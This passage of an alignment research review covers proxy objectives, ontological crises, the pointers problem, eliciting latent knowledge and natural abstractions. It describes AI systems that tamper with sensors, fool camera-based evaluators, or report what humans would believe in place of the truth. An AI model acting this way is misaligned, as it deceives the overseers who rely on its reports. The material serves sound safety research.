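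The theorem is that the condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. For any utility level u, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Suppose there are two attributes whose sum can't exceed 0, and an amount s of either contributes 1 − 2^(−s) to utility, so each further increase adds less utility and each further decrease removes more. Both attributes and utility start at 0. A robot that maximises only the first attribute raises it to t and lowers the second to −t. Utility is then −0.5 at t = 1, about −6.1 at t = 3 and about −1,022 at t = 10. If the second attribute can't fall below −1, the loss stops at 0.5.

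This result describes where optimisation ends, so it doesn't imply that an incomplete objective is worse than none. The recommender's designer would benefit from using the proxy and stopping at 5, but it is hard to know when to stop.

### Holding things fixed and revising the proxy

One remedy is a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any rise in the proxy then raises utility, because nothing else the person values has changed. This would be safe but useless for the recommender, because diversity and well-being at 7 take up 98 of the 100 units, and with the remaining 2 the system can't improve on 1 each for revenue and engagement quality. Such a robot is also hard to build, because the designer must get it to preserve many things without listing them.

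The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility that a little more of it brings, divided by the amount of the limited resource that it uses:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the recommender example, this equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for the other two, so the designer has picked the right proxy. By the time revenue and engagement quality reach 7, it is 0.07 for them and 0.5 for the other two, so the same proxy is now the worst possible pair.

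Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the J most sensitive attributes raises utility as long as the robot stays near its starting point and lowers an omitted attribute only if that frees resources for the proxy. Without the second condition, the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off at once.

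Combining the remedies gives a stronger result, because repeated rounds lead to the best possible state. In each round, the person names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot improves the balance between them while holding everything else fixed. For example, if the recommender starts with revenue and diversity, it moves both to 5, for a total of 18. A second round with engagement quality and well-being moves those to 5 as well, for a total of 20.

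However, the person in this model sees the whole state of the world before each choice. A designer who can't measure community well-being doesn't know its sensitivity, and so can't tell when the proxy has stopped being the right one. The person also has to change the proxy before the robot has moved too far, and the robot must not interfere.

### A goal written in a model that the agent replaces

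The recommender's proxy is incomplete, but it always has a definite value. A goal can lose its definite value if the agent replaces the model its programmers used to state the goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers specify this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may not refer to atoms.

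De Blanc translates the goal. He looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, and the agent then values a new state s at U(φ(s)), where U is the original utility function. If the map is stochastic, sending a new state to several old states with different probabilities, the agent takes the average of their utilities, weighted by probability.

His worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations. The agent can move left or right, and its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1. Every other location has utility 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

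To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a second map that goes from the old model to the new one, and he adjusts the two together so that each model can stand in for the other:

1. Start from a location in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the result of a move there, and translate the result back. This should match what the new model itself predicts.
2. Do the same in the other direction, using the new model to predict moves in the old one.
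3. Compare what the two models predict the sensor will show at corresponding locations. These predictions should match too.
4. Add up all the mismatches, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and choose the maps that make the sum as small as possible.

His program made small improvements from random starting points, and he kept the best of ten runs.

| Location in the new model | Corresponding location in the old model | Translated utility |
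|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the new middle location is recovered only 28% of the time, because the old model has no state for it. The loss is harmless here because all the inner locations have the same value under the goal.

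De Blanc considers one other answer just about plausible, that the agent should stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. In the old model, the right end was also the location three steps from the left end, and the utility function didn't specify which description the programmer meant. The fitting procedure resolves the ambiguity using the sensor, which shows "right end" only at the fifth location.

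He describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite list of states, and it would take too much computation for large ones.

### One old state that becomes two

Now suppose the agent discovers instead that the corridor has three ordinary locations, as before, but that its right end is two places, an alcove and the doorway of a fire exit. The sensor shows "right end" in both. Moving left from either leads to the same location, and moving right from that location leads to one or the other at random, so the agent can step back and try again until it reaches the one it wants. If asked, the programmer would say that standing in the alcove is worth 1 and blocking the exit is worth −10.

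The best map sends both places to the old right end, because no other old location gives the same sensor reading. Both places then have a utility of 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. A better procedure for fitting the map would not help, because each translated utility is an average of old utilities, all of which were 0 or 1, so no map can produce −10. The old function also doesn't indicate which place is better, since a programmer who wanted the exit blocked would have written the same function.

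The haulier in the small-world example needed to average the values of finer states. The corridor agent would have to work backwards from an average, but different sets of values can have the same average. If the agent is equally likely to end up in either place, a value of 1 for the old right end is consistent with the two places having values of 1 and 1, or 12 and −10.

The agent's new model in this example distinguishes the alcove from the doorway, so the agent has not lost any information about the world. It lacks the programmer's preference between the two, which the goal never contained. More memory or better sensors can't supply that preference. The agent has to get it from the programmer or infer it from other things the programmer has said or done.

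De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when they revise their picture of the world. He also suggests giving utilities to only some states of a model and letting the agent generalise to the rest. In the corridor, that would help only if at least one of those states involved doorways.

### Goals defined by what the agent perceives

An agent could avoid ontological crises if its goal referred only to its percepts, the inputs it receives, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way, always trying to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. In the corridor, the goal "receive the right-end reading" would survive the change from four locations to five without translation.

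De Blanc rejects this solution because people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes they want. An agent that values the signal itself may try to manipulate whatever produces it. If the corridor agent's sensor were a camera, the agent could hold a picture of the right end in front of the lens.

A goal over percepts also ignores every difference the sensor doesn't detect. The alcove and the doorway produce the same reading, so an agent that values only the reading will be indifferent between them even after it learns that one is a fire exit. Percepts are a reasonable basis for a goal when the sensor distinguishes everything that matters and the agent can't interfere with it. De Blanc notes that people and other animals rely partly, but not entirely, on this sort of reinforcement.

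### The pointers problem

People's goals depend on their models in much the same way. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that most of what people value consists of latent variables, which they infer but never observe directly. People's eyes receive patterns of light, but people care about trees, cars and other people. They also care about how these things really are, not just about their own estimates. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if they expect never to find out.

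An AI that learns from people's judgements has access only to their estimates. Suppose it shows them pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If X stands for everything they care about, they will rank each world by

E[ u(X) | pictures ]

The AI can raise this figure either by improving X or by favouring worlds that give better pictures. In Wentworth's example, mass killings take place in some worlds, but people rank a world low only if its pictures show mass graves. The AI concludes that people want killings kept out of the news.

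The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions instead. But people can't work out all the consequences of an action, and the model they use to predict those consequences may be wrong. It may not even include the action, just as a premodern thinker's model didn't include genetic engineering. Observing people's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI can learn nothing from a person's choices about how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices will never affect.

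Wentworth concludes that the AI's predictions may be wrong if it uses the person's model, but that its own model may not contain the variables the person cares about. An extreme case is someone who values the happiness of ghosts, since an accurate model will contain no ghosts.

Many concepts are more likely to have a counterpart in the AI's model. A tree is a pattern that recurs in many places, and studying one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to recognise the pattern. *Natural Latents* (2025) proposes conditions under which a latent variable in one model is guaranteed to have a translation into another. Even if the AI's model contains a matching variable, someone still has to identify it and make the goal refer to it.

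### The diamond in the vault

In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this difficulty into a concrete problem about training. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor receives images from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people, then carries it out. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and then take the diamond.

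The camera image is the same whether the diamond is safe or the thief has taken it, so people who watch the video can't tell the two situations apart. The predictor may still distinguish them, because if the screen is going to tear later, the predictor has to keep track of the screen to predict the later images. In that case, the system contains the information, but its goal doesn't refer to it, because the goal depends only on how the video looks to people. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting such information out "eliciting latent knowledge".

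The predictor could also lose the information entirely. If a thief replaced the diamond with a fake so good that no later image would differ, a predictor with limited memory could discard any record of the swap without making its later predictions worse. Questioning it afterwards could not then reveal whether the diamond had been replaced.

To extract the information when the predictor's internal state contains it, the researchers consider adding a reporter, a second part of the network that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, but this training could produce either of two very different reporters.

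A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, and the translator could find the diamond by searching through the points. Like de Blanc's φ, it converts from a more detailed model to the one in which people express their goals. A human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and answers with that.

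| Situation | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it from behind a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two situations correctly, but both reporters give the same answers in those situations, so training does not favour the direct translator. If people also label the third situation and get it wrong, training will favour the human simulator.

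Adding more cameras would make the system harder to fool. Christiano and colleagues agree this is sensible but doubt it would work against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They also think it unwise to rely on adding sensors faster than the AI can find ways around them.

### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

The researchers look for a better method by playing two roles. As the "builder", they propose a way to train the reporter, and as the "breaker", they describe a possible case in which that method would fail.

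In one proposal, a person secretly tampers with the vault and then labels the result. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong, because the viewer wouldn't know about the tampering. But a reporter could pass by simulating a viewer who considers every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still fail if the AI used a trick that depended on physics no person understood.

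People could try to close that gap by using AI assistants to speed up science until they understood as much as the predictor. This could fail because training a network to make good predictions may take far fewer resources than gaining the same knowledge in a form that people can follow. More ambitiously, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But that model might contain no variable for diamonds or thieves, and people would then face an ontological crisis of their own.

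Other proposals penalise something about how the reporter works:

- **Complexity.** The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which seems more complicated than a dictionary between two sets of variables. But the dictionary grows with the predictor's model, and if that is large enough, translating becomes the more complicated task.
- **Computing time.** The direct translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning. The counterexample is that this reasoning may be easy on all the training questions. Christiano and colleagues find this the most hopeful of their early penalties, since a well-chosen set of questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.
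- **Reliance on the finished video.** An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, without waiting for the images. But if a thief disables the camera first and steals the diamond later, it is settled that people will be fooled before it is settled that the theft will happen. A dishonest reporter could then answer even sooner than an honest one.

These counterexamples assume that the predictor and the people both reason with tidy networks of probabilities, which is one reason to call them far-fetched. Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works for messy, realistic systems should also work on a simple one. They also want a method that will keep working as AI systems surpass people, when there may be little time to repair one that breaks.

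Like Rakelly's counterexamples about training objectives, these don't show how often the bad outcome would occur. The researchers were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty comes from differences in ontology, and thought it might be 50% or 5%.

### A proof about training on behaviour

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives part of this argument a mathematical form. It represents training as a causal diagram in which the developers observe only some of the variables, and the reward can depend only on those.

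The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can judge an answer about sunshine only by what they infer from the reports. Suppose they infer sunshine from warmth, and both this inference and the AI's own judgement are right for every day in the training data. An AI that gives its own judgement then earns the same reward as one that gives the answer the developers would infer. Their answers would differ on a warm, overcast day, when the developers would wrongly infer sunshine.

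The theorem is that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Eliminating the mistakes people make when they label data would therefore not be enough to guarantee honesty.

The result doesn't imply that dishonest agents are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings, such as the penalties on the reporter. Friedl and colleagues assume that every question names a variable in a shared model of the environment, which sets aside the problem of translating between ontologies. Their theorem therefore implies that training can fail to produce honesty even when the AI and its developers use the same concepts.

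### Mapping between human and machine concepts

In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but people watching a video sometimes gave it credit when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025) start from this failure in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* and propose to model what the evaluator believes, so that the credit goes to the behaviour the evaluator thought had occurred.

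They describe a person's ontology as a list of features, such as "the hand has grasped the ball". Let λᵢ be how strongly feature i is really present, εᵢ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and Rᵢ how much the evaluator values it. Then

true value = Σ λᵢ Rᵢ

evaluator's score = Σ εᵢ Rᵢ

Suppose grasping is the only feature, and the evaluator gives a score of 1 to a hand that is merely in front of the ball. A learner that ignores the evaluator's beliefs assigns this position a value of 1. A learner that accounts for the evaluator's belief that the hand grasped the ball (ε = 1) assigns the value of 1 to grasping instead. Since the hand did not grasp the ball (λ = 0), this second learner gives the actual behaviour a value of 0.

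Knowing the evaluator's beliefs isn't always enough to work out how much it values each feature. Suppose the evaluator always assumes that a grasped ball is also undamaged. A score of 3 might then mean that the grasp is worth 3 and the lack of damage 0, or that they are worth 1 and 2. The learner can't work out the value of a grasp that crushes the ball, for the same reason that the corridor agent couldn't choose between the alcove and the doorway. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about different observations.

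Nobody has a complete list of a person's features. Lang and Forré prove that a different list can replace it if weighted sums of its features (a linear map) reproduce the person's features in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest obtaining such a list from a large pretrained model. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders, a type of small network, to convert the internal states of language models into features that people can interpret, also by a linear map, which is one reason for optimism. Their work includes no experiment on this proposal.

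There is better evidence that language models contain information missing from their answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could predict from a model's internal state whether a claim was true, even when the text was misleading. Other researchers found signals related to truth without labelled examples.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the experimenters inserted one of nine concepts into a language model's internal state, so they knew what information was present. They then had the model pick the concept from a list. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes 3.17 bits, and with the most successful prompt the model's answers carried 1.66 bits about the inserted concept. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

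The amount also depended on the prompt. With a different prompt, the answers carried 0.61 bits, which rose to 1.05 when the experimenters added a document favourable to the idea of introspection. A model's failure to report something is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone. However, all nine concepts had ordinary names, so the experiment did not test whether a model can report a concept that has no name.

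*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way to use such hidden knowledge. During training, the model learns to respond to evaluators of different quality. After training, its developers ask it to respond as it would to an ideal evaluator, although no evaluator in training was ideal. If the training rewards only the model's outputs, Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that it can't guarantee honest answers. The model might instead have become a human simulator that reports what a very careful person would believe.

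## Do different agents keep the same information?

If capable agents all simplified the world in similar ways, a person's goals would be much easier to express in a machine's model. The machine's model would probably contain concepts such as trees, people and diamonds, because a person's does. Some researchers argue for this convergence from the structure of the physical world, some argue for it from what an agent needs to know to reach many goals, and some have looked for it by comparing trained neural networks.

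### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, calls his version the natural abstraction hypothesis. It combines three claims:

1. The world has low-dimensional summaries. A few numbers about an object contain nearly all the information in it that matters to things far away.
2. Many different kinds of learner find these summaries.
3. Most human concepts are among them.

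In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth illustrates the first claim with a water bottle. The bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. The other details about the particles make little difference elsewhere because things directly affect only their neighbours. Information has to pass through many stages to travel far, and if it lost 1% at every stage, less than 1% would remain after 500 stages. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" is that only information that survives each stage almost perfectly can matter at a great distance.

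This theorem supports the first claim but does not cover learners. As evidence for the other two, Wentworth cites how babies learn words. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, so a baby that considered them all would need an astronomical number of examples. Babies need one or two, which suggests that they start with a short list of likely concepts. But babies have similar brains, so this is better evidence that people share concepts with each other than that machines will share human concepts.

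Wentworth also concedes that good performance alone doesn't force agents to organise information the same way. An agent could encrypt everything it perceives, store what looks like noise, and decrypt it in time to act perfectly. He expects the similarity to come from training, which may favour solutions that still work when the data or the network change slightly.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell ask when a variable in one agent's model must have a counterpart in another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about several parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables. A natural latent is one that meets two conditions:

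1. The parts are independent of each other once the agent knows the latent.
2. The agent can work out the latent from any one of the parts. If the parts are small, a looser version requires any sufficiently large group of them.

Suppose a mint makes two kinds of trick coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Alice watches two batches of tosses of one of these coins. If she doesn't know which kind it is, she will expect mostly heads in the second batch after seeing mostly heads in the first. Once she knows the kind, she can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the kind of coin meets the first condition. How closely it meets the second condition depends on how well she can infer the kind from a single batch.

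| Tosses in each batch | Uncertainty about the kind of coin after seeing one batch (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.002 |

With 25 tosses in each batch, the kind of coin is very nearly a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice is guaranteed to be able to work out her latent from Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Bob may describe each coin by its centre of mass and never have thought about kinds of coin. But his variable must account for everything the two batches have in common, and both batches reveal the kind of coin, so his variable must reveal it too. The result also holds approximately. With batches of 25, Bob's variable leaves at most about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

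If Alice's latent is not natural, the guarantee fails. Bob could use the complete record of the first batch as his latent variable, because once he knows it, he can't learn anything new about the first batch from the second. Alice's latent then has a counterpart in Bob's model only if it can be determined from the first batch.

Some situations have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. This chance fully explains why two batches of 1,000 tosses resemble each other, but it can't be determined exactly from either batch. Either batch nearly always shows whether the coin favours heads, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. But knowing which side the coin favours doesn't fully explain the resemblance, because a batch with 90% heads and one with 55% heads lead to different predictions about the other batch. Wentworth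 and Lorell still expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent over 1,000 rolls, because any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate of it.

The theorem assumes that both agents already predict the observations equally well. If Bob has merged the two kinds of trick coin to save memory, he will expect half the flips in the second batch to be heads whatever happened in the first, and his model may contain nothing that corresponds to Alice's variable. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive reason, though not a proof, to expect agents with limited memory to keep natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that can fully explain how the parts are related, so storing it is an efficient way to predict one part from another.

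### What an agent with many goals has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) base their argument for convergence on what agents can do. They prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The agent need not act optimally or economise on memory.

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. The agent sees its state fully and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the workshop, then switch on the lamp", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its probability of success may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best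 agent would succeed with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds with probability at least 0.72.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between two incompatible ways of meeting a goal. In a simplified version, pressing a lever turns on a light with probability P. An agent that goes left succeeds if the light comes on at most k times in 100 presses, and an agent that goes right succeeds if it comes on more than k times. If P is 0.3, a good agent goes right when k is 20 and left when k is 40. Dividing the value of k at which the agent's choice changes by 100 gives an estimate of P.

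Richens and colleagues prove that someone who sees only such choices can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this bound for an agent with δ = 0.1.

| Depth of goals | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The model has to become more accurate as the goals become longer, but it can still miss rare events even when the goals are fairly long. At a depth of 51, the bound still allows an agent to assign zero probability to an event whose true probability is 0.02, like the alarm in this report's opening example.

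The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If all of an agent's goals concern the next state, it only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely that is. In the extreme case where all actions have the same effects, an agent that always takes the first action is optimal for every immediate goal, whatever those effects are, so nothing about them can be learned from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can extract even a partial model from the choices of every optimal short-sighted agent.

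They also tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. But the recovered probabilities were accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't see the full state, and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

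The recovered probabilities describe the actual environment, unlike the beliefs an observer can attribute to a thermostat. Richens and colleagues caution that the agent may not use this information to plan. The theorem also depends on which goals the agent can reach. If they all concern the light, the agent doesn't need to know the colour of the lever, however many goals there are. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model needs to capture only selected properties relevant to its purpose. Two very capable agents could therefore have accurate models of different parts of the world.

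### Measuring similarity between trained networks

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known empirical claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their arguments is that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that must perform many tasks.

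"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures how similarly two networks represent data by comparing neighbours. To compare a vision network with a language network, it uses a collection of images with captions. For each image, it finds the ten other images that the vision network represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language network represents as most similar to that image's caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to each other. On images and captions from Wikipedia, language networks that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision networks.

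In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways that a network's size alone can raise such scores. Some measures give higher scores to networks with more numbers per layer, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

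To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues randomly matched the images with the wrong captions, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what these shuffled pairs produced. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. For CKA, a common measure of overall structure, the correlation between similarity and the language network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the trend, so convergence in overall structure remains an open question.

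Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. The original test used 1,024 images, so the ten nearest were the nearest 1% of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated it with much larger collections. A vision network and a language network shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 images, but only 0.08 with 15 million. Both figures are well above chance. In the larger collection, though, the vision network's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while the language network's might be captions about the same model of car. Pairs of networks that both handled images, or both handled text, still shared 35–62% of their neighbours. The agreement between vision and language held steady when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of each collection instead of the nearest ten.

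Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language networks, including many newer ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer networks did not continue the earlier trend towards greater similarity with vision networks. Longer captions increased the similarity, but the gains levelled off at 100–250 words. They also compared how networks ordered all the distances between images in a standard set of labelled photographs. Agreement between vision and language networks was only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision networks. For CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences, the figure was 83–92%. Koepke and colleagues interpret this as agreement about broad categories and disagreement about detail. However, agreement within single categories reached 77–85% of the level for two vision networks, which fits this interpretation less well.

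Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language networks with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that networks with random parameters were more similar to each other than trained networks were. The trained networks represented their inputs in similar ways but differed in the later processing that produced their answers. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

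Whether high or low, these scores are weak evidence about goal-relevant information. Two networks could agree about nearly all neighbours and still differ on whether a picture shows a diamond or a screen displaying one, because that distinction hardly affects the average. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly warns that researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation unless they have a stricter account of what a representation is about. It suggests analysing representations through the tasks they serve.

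Two networks can also score low when they keep the same information, because they can arrange it differently. A simple map between them may still exist, even if it is hard to find without paired examples. In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match the representations of separately trained networks without any examples of which items belonged together. They succeeded on only one of five datasets, a set of ordinary photographs with captions. For three-dimensional chest scans, 200 scans paired with their written reports were enough to learn a simple map between the networks. Using this map, they identified medical findings better than a system trained from the start on paired scans and reports.

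Most of these studies compare networks that process fixed images or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored the question for networks that predict the effects of actions, the case closest to the theorem about general agents.

### Different goals, senses and budgets

In a discussion of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, a post by Wentworth, one commenter points out that the best way to compress data without losing anything doesn't depend on what one wants. The best way to compress it with losses does. Suppose a gambler and a collector each have room for one bit about a trick coin. The gambler should store which side it favours, and the collector which of two years is stamped on it. Both facts are easy to check and useful for predicting later observations, but neither person's memory contains the other's. The same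 applies to agents with many goals if the goals come from different families. (Berke and colleagues have used simulations to study how having many goals affects perception.)

Another commenter argues that people's concepts depend on their work and tools. Traditional Polynesian navigators picture a third island, besides the two they are travelling between, and track its position against the stars. This island may be imaginary. Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding this method, and some thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies. The navigators had as much trouble understanding maps drawn from above.

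Wentworth agrees that people don't all use the same concepts. A tribe on an equatorial island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural concepts are separate from one another, with no continuous range of slightly different ones in between. Two people who both have a natural concept of snow can therefore tell that they mean the same thing. This would make a shared concept easy to identify, but it wouldn't guarantee that an AI will have the concept.

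Agents' senses also limit convergence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so a network trained on touch alone may never represent colour. An agent's knowledge also depends on the kinds of change it must cope with. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can reach every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Richens and Everitt had earlier found that agents need causal knowledge to adapt when the environment changes.

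Human concepts may also depend on facts about people that another kind of agent has little reason to learn. The commenter who made the point about compression suggests that "tree" depends mostly on trees, while "justice" also depends on human social instincts and their particular evolutionary history. A physical fact can also matter to people without being natural in Wentworth's sense. He says that if only one tree survived the destruction of the Earth, much of its genetic sequence would not help predict anything far away and so would not be a natural abstraction, though a botanist might still want to preserve it.

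### Shared models and opposed goals

Even if an AI's model contained everything people care about, its goals could still differ from theirs. Two chess players can represent the board identically while each tries to beat the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can help an agent pursue any well-defined objective. A better model of the vault helps both the guard and the thief, because both need to know where the diamond is.

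## Simulated evolution and experiments with people

Most vision scientists think natural selection gave people broadly accurate perception, because ancestors who saw things as they were survived more often. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue instead that selection favours perception that tracks how useful things are, and that such perception usually hides what those things are like.

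### The interface theory of perception

In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare perception to a computer desktop. The icon for a file may be blue, rectangular and in the top right corner, but the file has none of these properties. The icon is useful because dragging it to the bin deletes the file, and a user who had to deal with transistors would get less done. On their theory, physical objects are like icons, and space and time are like the desktop.

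The evidence comes from simulated competitions for territory. In one version, each territory holds between 0 and 100 units of a resource, with every amount equally likely. The payoff is highest near 50 units and falls on both sides, as with water or salt, where too little and too much are both harmful. The animals can see only four colours, so many different amounts look the same to them.

Hoffman and colleagues call perception veridical if it preserves the structure of the world, which here is the order of the amounts. Suppose, to simplify, that the payoff rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the amount goes from 0 to 50, then falls steadily back to 0. The table shows a veridical way to use the four colours and one that tracks the payoff instead.

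| Colour | Amounts, if perception preserves order | Amounts, if perception tracks payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0–25 | 0–12.5 and 87.5–100 |
| Yellow | 25–50 | 12.5–25 and 75–87.5 |
| Green | 50–75 | 25–37.5 and 62.5–75 |
| Blue | 75–100 | 37.5–62.5 |

An animal that picks the better-looking of two territories earns 65.6 on average if its perception tracks payoff, but 62.5 if its perception preserves order. If it knew the exact amounts, it would earn 66.7. The order-preserving animal wastes half its colours, because yellow and green indicate the same payoff, and so do red and blue. With eight colours, which would take one more bit, it could earn as much as the other animal.

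In the simulations, animals whose perception tracked payoff routinely drove animals with veridical perception to extinction. Adding territories or resources did not help the veridical animals, and a penalty for gathering information generally put them at a greater disadvantage. They had a chance only when the payoff was monotonic, meaning that it always rose, or always fell, as the amount of a resource increased.

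Hoffman and colleagues give two reasons to expect monotonic payoffs to be unusual. First, animals have to keep many quantities within limits. Second, almost none of the functions that could relate payoff to amount are monotonic. The second reason is weak because payoff functions in nature are not a random sample of all possible functions.

### Fitness beats truth

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) offers a proof as well as simulations. It compares two animals that receive the same sensory signals but use them differently. The "Truth" animal identifies the state of the world that most probably caused each signal, then picks the signal whose most probable cause has the highest fitness. The "Fitness-only" animal averages the fitness of every state that could have caused the signal, weighted by probability.

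In their example, an animal has to choose between two signals, each of which could come from any of three foods.

| Food | How common it is | Chance that it gives signal 1 | Chance that it gives signal 2 | Fitness from eating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Signal 1 most probably comes from B, and signal 2 from C. The Truth animal therefore expects 4 from signal 1 and 3 from signal 2, and chooses signal 1. But signal 2 has a 1 in 5 chance of coming from the very nutritious food A, compared with 1 in 13 for signal 1. Averaged over all three foods, signal 1 is worth 5 and signal 2 6.6, so the Fitness-only animal chooses signal 2 and does better.

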